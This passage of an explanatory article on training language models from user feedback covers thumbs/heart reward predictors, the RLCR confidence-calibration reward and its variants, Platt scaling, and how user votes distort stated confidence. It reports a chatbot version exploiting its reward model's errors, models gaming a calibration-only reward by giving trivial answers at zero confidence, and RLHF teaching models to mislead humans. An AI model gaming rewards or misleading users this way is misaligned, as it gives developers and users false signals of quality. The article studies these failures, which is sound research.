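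The team concluded that V12 had learned to exploit the first reward model's errors. V12 also used far too many emojis. The team decided to keep later versions below a 65% win rate, ideally at 60%, and to treat strong disagreement between the two reward models as a cause for concern. The next three versions kept to these limits, and engagement rose again. In V14, the two engagement measures were up by 8.8% and 11.2%.

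Nie and colleagues cite V12 as one reason for not using thumbs predictors as a direct reward. But they explain the failure as a problem with reward models in general, and annotators' choices were the main source of reward. Their explanation doesn't show that thumbs caused the problem, or that annotators' choices alone would have been safe.

Some unwanted habits can develop without a faulty reward. In another experiment, the researchers removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

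The team eventually kept two of the predictors, for thumbs-up and for whether the user would continue, and used them only to help rank candidate replies. The ranking still depends mainly on the preference model trained on annotators' choices. The program generates several replies to a prompt, selects the best one if its score is high enough, and adds it to the examples that the next version is trained to imitate.

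Ranking limits how much a faulty predictor can change the model's replies. If 1% of replies contain a needless farewell and the program picks the best of ten, a predictor that always prefers farewells can raise their share to at most about 10%. Reinforcement learning can compound the error over thousands of steps, because each starts from the result of the last. Ranking can also accumulate errors if each version learns from its predecessor's selected replies, but developers can check every version before they train the next.

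### The case for keeping thumbs

Users know what they wanted from a conversation, but an annotator reading it later may not. They also ask about things that no laboratory would think to put in a test. OpenAI still describes thumbs as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Even when many disliked messages are good, as on BlenderBot 3, developers can use a thumbs-down to find conversations worth reading.

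Thumbs also agree with other measures of what people prefer. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that their predictors of thumbs-up and of continued conversation correlated highly with their annotator-trained reward model, and that all three gave similar results when comparing versions. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that any of them measures quality. Before further training, the annotator-trained models picked the preferred reply only 50% to 55% of the time on later batches of choices that annotators made while chatting, barely better than chance.

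The best evidence in favour of this reward comes from comparing whole models. Han and colleagues scored the replies of ten past versions of Meta's chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted probability of a heart correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried it. A developer can therefore estimate before release whether people will like a new version more or less than the current one.

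However, none of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. For two later versions that were, the average predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predictions overestimated both gains and did not reveal that some of the hearts might come from needless farewells. The scores were also not calibrated to everyday use. The untrained version's average score was 0.022, about 22 times the real rate of hearts, probably in large part because the reward model was trained on data in which hearts were 100 times as common.

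Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to block a release that people would like less, alongside separate tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They write that the predictor would put too much weight on a positive tone if it were used alone.

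## Teaching a language model to state its confidence from right-or-wrong marks

Right-or-wrong marks can also teach a language model to state how sure it is. The model gives an answer and a confidence score, a judge marks the answer right or wrong, and training uses the mark to adjust both. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which several later papers have tested. In the original experiments, a program marked each answer by comparing it with a known solution, so the results show what training can do when nearly all the marks are correct.

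### Making a confident guess costly

To train models to reason, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.60 whether it states a confidence of 0.6 or 1.0. This reward also doesn't discourage wild guesses, because a wrong answer gets the same 0 as "I don't know".

RLCR subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from this reward. Let q be the confidence the model states, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

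reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the average of y is p, and the average Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
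|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The highest average score an answer can get is p², where p is its chance of being right, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right can score at most 0.09 on average. The model could be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0, but it would score 0.

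*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets the RLCR reward in terms of users who each rely on an answer only if its confidence reaches their own threshold t. They gain 1 − t if the answer is right and lose t if it is wrong, so a cautious user with a threshold of 0.9 gains 0.1 from a right answer and loses 0.9 from a wrong one. The RLCR reward is exactly twice the average net gain over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

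The balance between the two terms matters. If developers reward calibration alone, reporting an honest confidence of p earns −p(1 − p) on average. Unless the model is certain, that is worse than the 0 it would earn for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues tried this, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. Doubling the Brier penalty is a subtler mistake. Honest confidence then earns 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions.

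Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested the doubled penalty on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. On one of four datasets, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On one of the two mathematics datasets, it fell to zero. The doubled penalty did almost no damage on the remaining two datasets, so a developer could easily test a faulty reward and miss the problem. With the single penalty, as in RLCR, accuracy stayed within about two points of its level under the plain 1-or-0 reward.

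Squaring the error also matters. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes penalizing the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.48 if the model states a confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 if it states 1.0, so this penalty would train the model to state 1.0.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

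Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B in two experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. In both, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

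They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence. In each group they took the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.20 means confidence was off by 20 percentage points on average. The "extra classifier" in the table is a second model of the same size, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

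| Training | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| 1-or-0 reward, extra classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
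| 1-or-0 reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| 1-or-0 reward, extra classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar tasks, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point, well within the margin of error. On unfamiliar tasks, training with the 1-or-0 reward left the model worse calibrated than it was before training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning and preference training damage calibration, while training a model to imitate labelled answers preserves it. RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was roughly half that of the 1-or-0 reward, but its confidence was still off by 21 or 25 points, which is poor.

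The average also combines errors in opposite directions. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model was right on 12% of SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, with a calibration error of 0.34. On the much easier CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time, with an error of 0.30. It must have been mostly overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second, because accuracies so close to 0% and 100% leave little room for errors in the other direction. Its confidence evidently varied much less than the difficulty of the questions.

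One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. Both trained models gave a wrong name, but the one trained on the 1-or-0 reward stated 100% confidence and the RLCR model stated 25%. As *TruthRL* (2025) points out, RLCR doesn't teach a model to refuse, so the developer has to decide whether to show users a name with 25% confidence. TruthRL teaches a model to refuse by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

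The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they told the model trained on the 1-or-0 reward to write an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The researchers also had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by the model's stated confidence in it. This weighted vote was right more often than a simple majority vote.

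### Training the confidence and leaving the answers alone

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used a logarithmic reward: log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong, where q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, so this reward also favours honest confidence. It penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.99, with no upper limit, so the researchers kept the confidence slightly above 0 and below 1.

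The logarithmic reward gives no bonus for a right answer, so on its own it would also encourage deliberate mistakes. To prevent this, the researchers had the model answer first and trained only the confidence it stated afterward.

The researchers used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the trivia collection TriviaQA, and asked the model to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training reduced calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The model also got much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, rose from 59% to 86%. A small separate program that read the model's internal state had an equally low calibration error but ranked the answers slightly less well, at 82%.

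On unfamiliar medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, it rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.29, but the ranking improved from 54% to 64%.

The two papers used different models and tests, so their figures don't show which method is better. Damani and colleagues built their own version of confidence-only training, with a Brier reward instead of a logarithmic one. In the HotpotQA experiment, this version had calibration errors of 0.08 on familiar tasks and 0.25 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for RLCR. But the researchers may not have tuned it as carefully as RLCR, their own method.

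Combining the logarithmic penalty with a reward for right answers is risky. Damani and colleagues tried this on a guessing game in which the model was nearly always unsure. It learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, while the RLCR model guessed right 34% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty answered normally and did only slightly worse than RLCR.

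### Models that keep stating 90%

A reward that is highest for honest confidence doesn't guarantee that the trained model will state its confidence honestly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, says RLCR provides the right incentive and advises developers to check calibration on fresh data. That advice looks sensible given results with newer models. When Damani and colleagues applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.03 for the older Qwen model.

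*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that training the larger Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward failed completely. Over 437 training steps, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The paper notes that the researchers had done little tuning, so better settings might have worked.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled answers from three recent models before any confidence training and found that the models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so a model that hardly ever states low confidence has little chance to learn that doing so earns a reward.

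For a single answer, the push towards a given confidence value is proportional to

how often the model states it × (average reward for stating it − average reward overall)

Suppose an answer is right 30% of the time, and the model states 0.9 in 99 of 100 attempts and 0.3 in the other. Stating 0.3 earns 0.36 more than stating 0.9, but because the model rarely states 0.3, the push towards it is only about 0.0036. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.09, or 25 times as strong.

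When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, the calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It shifted between a few high confidence values until their average was about right. On the harder of two mathematics tests, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues' own run with Qwen3-8B did somewhat better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, improving from 53% to 58% on HotpotQA and by more on unfamiliar tasks.

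Wang and colleagues' remedy is to show the model a full range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the share of attempts that were right and its own mark, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average over all 50 is still 0.6. The model then learns to state these targets from a selection of attempts in which high and low values are equally common. Across 16 benchmarks, this preparation improved calibration and ranking for RLCR and four similar methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

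*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that RLCR leaves a model overconfident on mathematics and almost never willing to state a very low confidence. Long answers pose a further problem because they contain many claims, which may differ between two attempts at the same question. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that the reward then depends more on which claims the model happened to make than on how well it judged them.

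### Refitting the scores

It is much cheaper to leave the model alone and correct its confidence scores afterwards. The usual method is Platt scaling, which learns from answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong how to convert stated confidence into a calibrated probability. In terms of odds,

new odds = e^b × (old odds)^a

It learns only two numbers, a and b, by finding the values that make the observed marks most probable.

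Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time when it states 0.9, and 30% of the time when it states 0.6. The best fit is then a = 0.70 and b = −1.13. A stated 0.9 has odds of 9, which the formula converts to odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.60. A stated 0.6 becomes 0.30. The formula also corrects values that the marked answers didn't include, so a stated 0.8 becomes 0.46.

Platt scaling can work extremely well by the usual measure, calibration error. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) took four sets of answers from small models, fitted the scaling on half of each set, and tested it on the other half. Calibration error fell from between 0.18 and 0.57 to between 0.01 and 0.04 across the four sets.

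But Platt scaling adds no knowledge about individual answers. As long as *a* is positive, it keeps answers in the same order of confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a positive *a* in all 22 combinations of model and task that it tested. If a model states 0.9 for every answer and is right 60% of the time, the method changes every score to 0.60, which still doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

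Still, it helps a lot to know how often a model is right on a given kind of question. Suppose every answer from the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model were given a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset. By the paper's figures, the average Brier score across the six unfamiliar datasets would be 0.17, better than the 0.21 from the model's own confidence. The comparison is unfair to RLCR, because the accuracies come from marked answers in every dataset and RLCR had none from these six. A developer who has such answers can also apply Platt scaling to an RLCR model's scores, which keeps whatever ability the model has gained to rank its answers.

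The fit also depends on the questions. According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), it should hold for new data of the same kind. But there is no reason to expect a conversion fitted on trivia to suit medical questions.

### When the marks come from users

Marking answers against a key can still produce errors. HotpotQA's key gives the actor Jacques Sernas's nationality as "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4, and the exact-match test would have marked that answer wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors may affect the confidence a model learns to state.

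Users' votes would have a much larger effect. Damani and colleagues' proof holds for any yes-or-no signal, whether or not the signal records truth, so if thumbs replace the checked marks, the model earns most by stating the probability of a thumbs-up. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose every user votes, and users approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, the share of its answers that get a thumbs-up is

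0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70

The model then earns 0.49 on average by stating 0.70 and only 0.48 by stating the true 0.60. It learns to state 0.70, which is calibrated to approval but not to truth. The same users would distort other confidence scores by different amounts:

| Chance that the answer is right | Confidence the model learns to state |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 |
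| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 |

An answer that is certainly wrong still gets a confidence of 0.40. If users approved everything, the model would learn to state 1.0 for every answer, true or false.

Who votes matters as well. If users who dislike an answer are 2.5 times as likely to vote as those who like it, only 48% of the votes in the first example are thumbs-up. A model trained only on answers with votes would then learn to state 0.48, which is too low instead of too high.

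Training on votes can also change the answers themselves. In the earlier example, 63% of people wrongly believed that Barack Obama had not won a Grammy. If everyone votes as they believe, the false answer "no" earns 0.63², or 0.40, and the true answer "yes" earns 0.37², or 0.14. A model trained on those votes would learn to answer "no" with a confidence of 0.63, even if it had the facts to answer correctly.

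None of the experiments above trained a model on users' votes to state confidence in its own answers and then compared that confidence with the truth. The nearest test is *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trained models to predict what share of people would prefer one reply to another. Each training example had one person's choice, and the reward was a Brier score. The models' predictions came to match the actual split of opinion much more closely, and 50,000 examples with one vote each improved them more than 5,000 examples with ten votes each. This supports half of the illustration, that single votes and a Brier reward can teach a model to state a rate of approval. The study did not test whether people preferred the truer reply.

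*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured correctness and human approval separately, on reading questions and programming tasks. It reports that training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct. The 40% approval rate for wrong answers may therefore rise during training. If it rose to 60%, the model in the first example would learn to state a confidence of 0.78 while still being right 60% of the time.

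A developer who knows both approval rates can undo the distortion by subtracting the approval rate for wrong answers and dividing by the gap between the two rates:

(0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this correction on the rewards themselves. The researchers deliberately marked 10% of wrong mathematics answers as right and 20% of right ones as wrong. Models trained with the corrected rewards solved more problems than those trained on the faulty marks, and nearly as many as those trained on marks without the added errors. The researchers did not measure the models' stated confidence in this test.

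The developer needs a sample of checked answers to learn the two rates for real users. The correction also assumes that the rates are the same for every question, and this assumption fails for popular misconceptions. On the Grammy question, the correction would change the false answer's 0.63 to 0.46 and the true answer's 0.37 to −0.06, so the model would still prefer the false answer.
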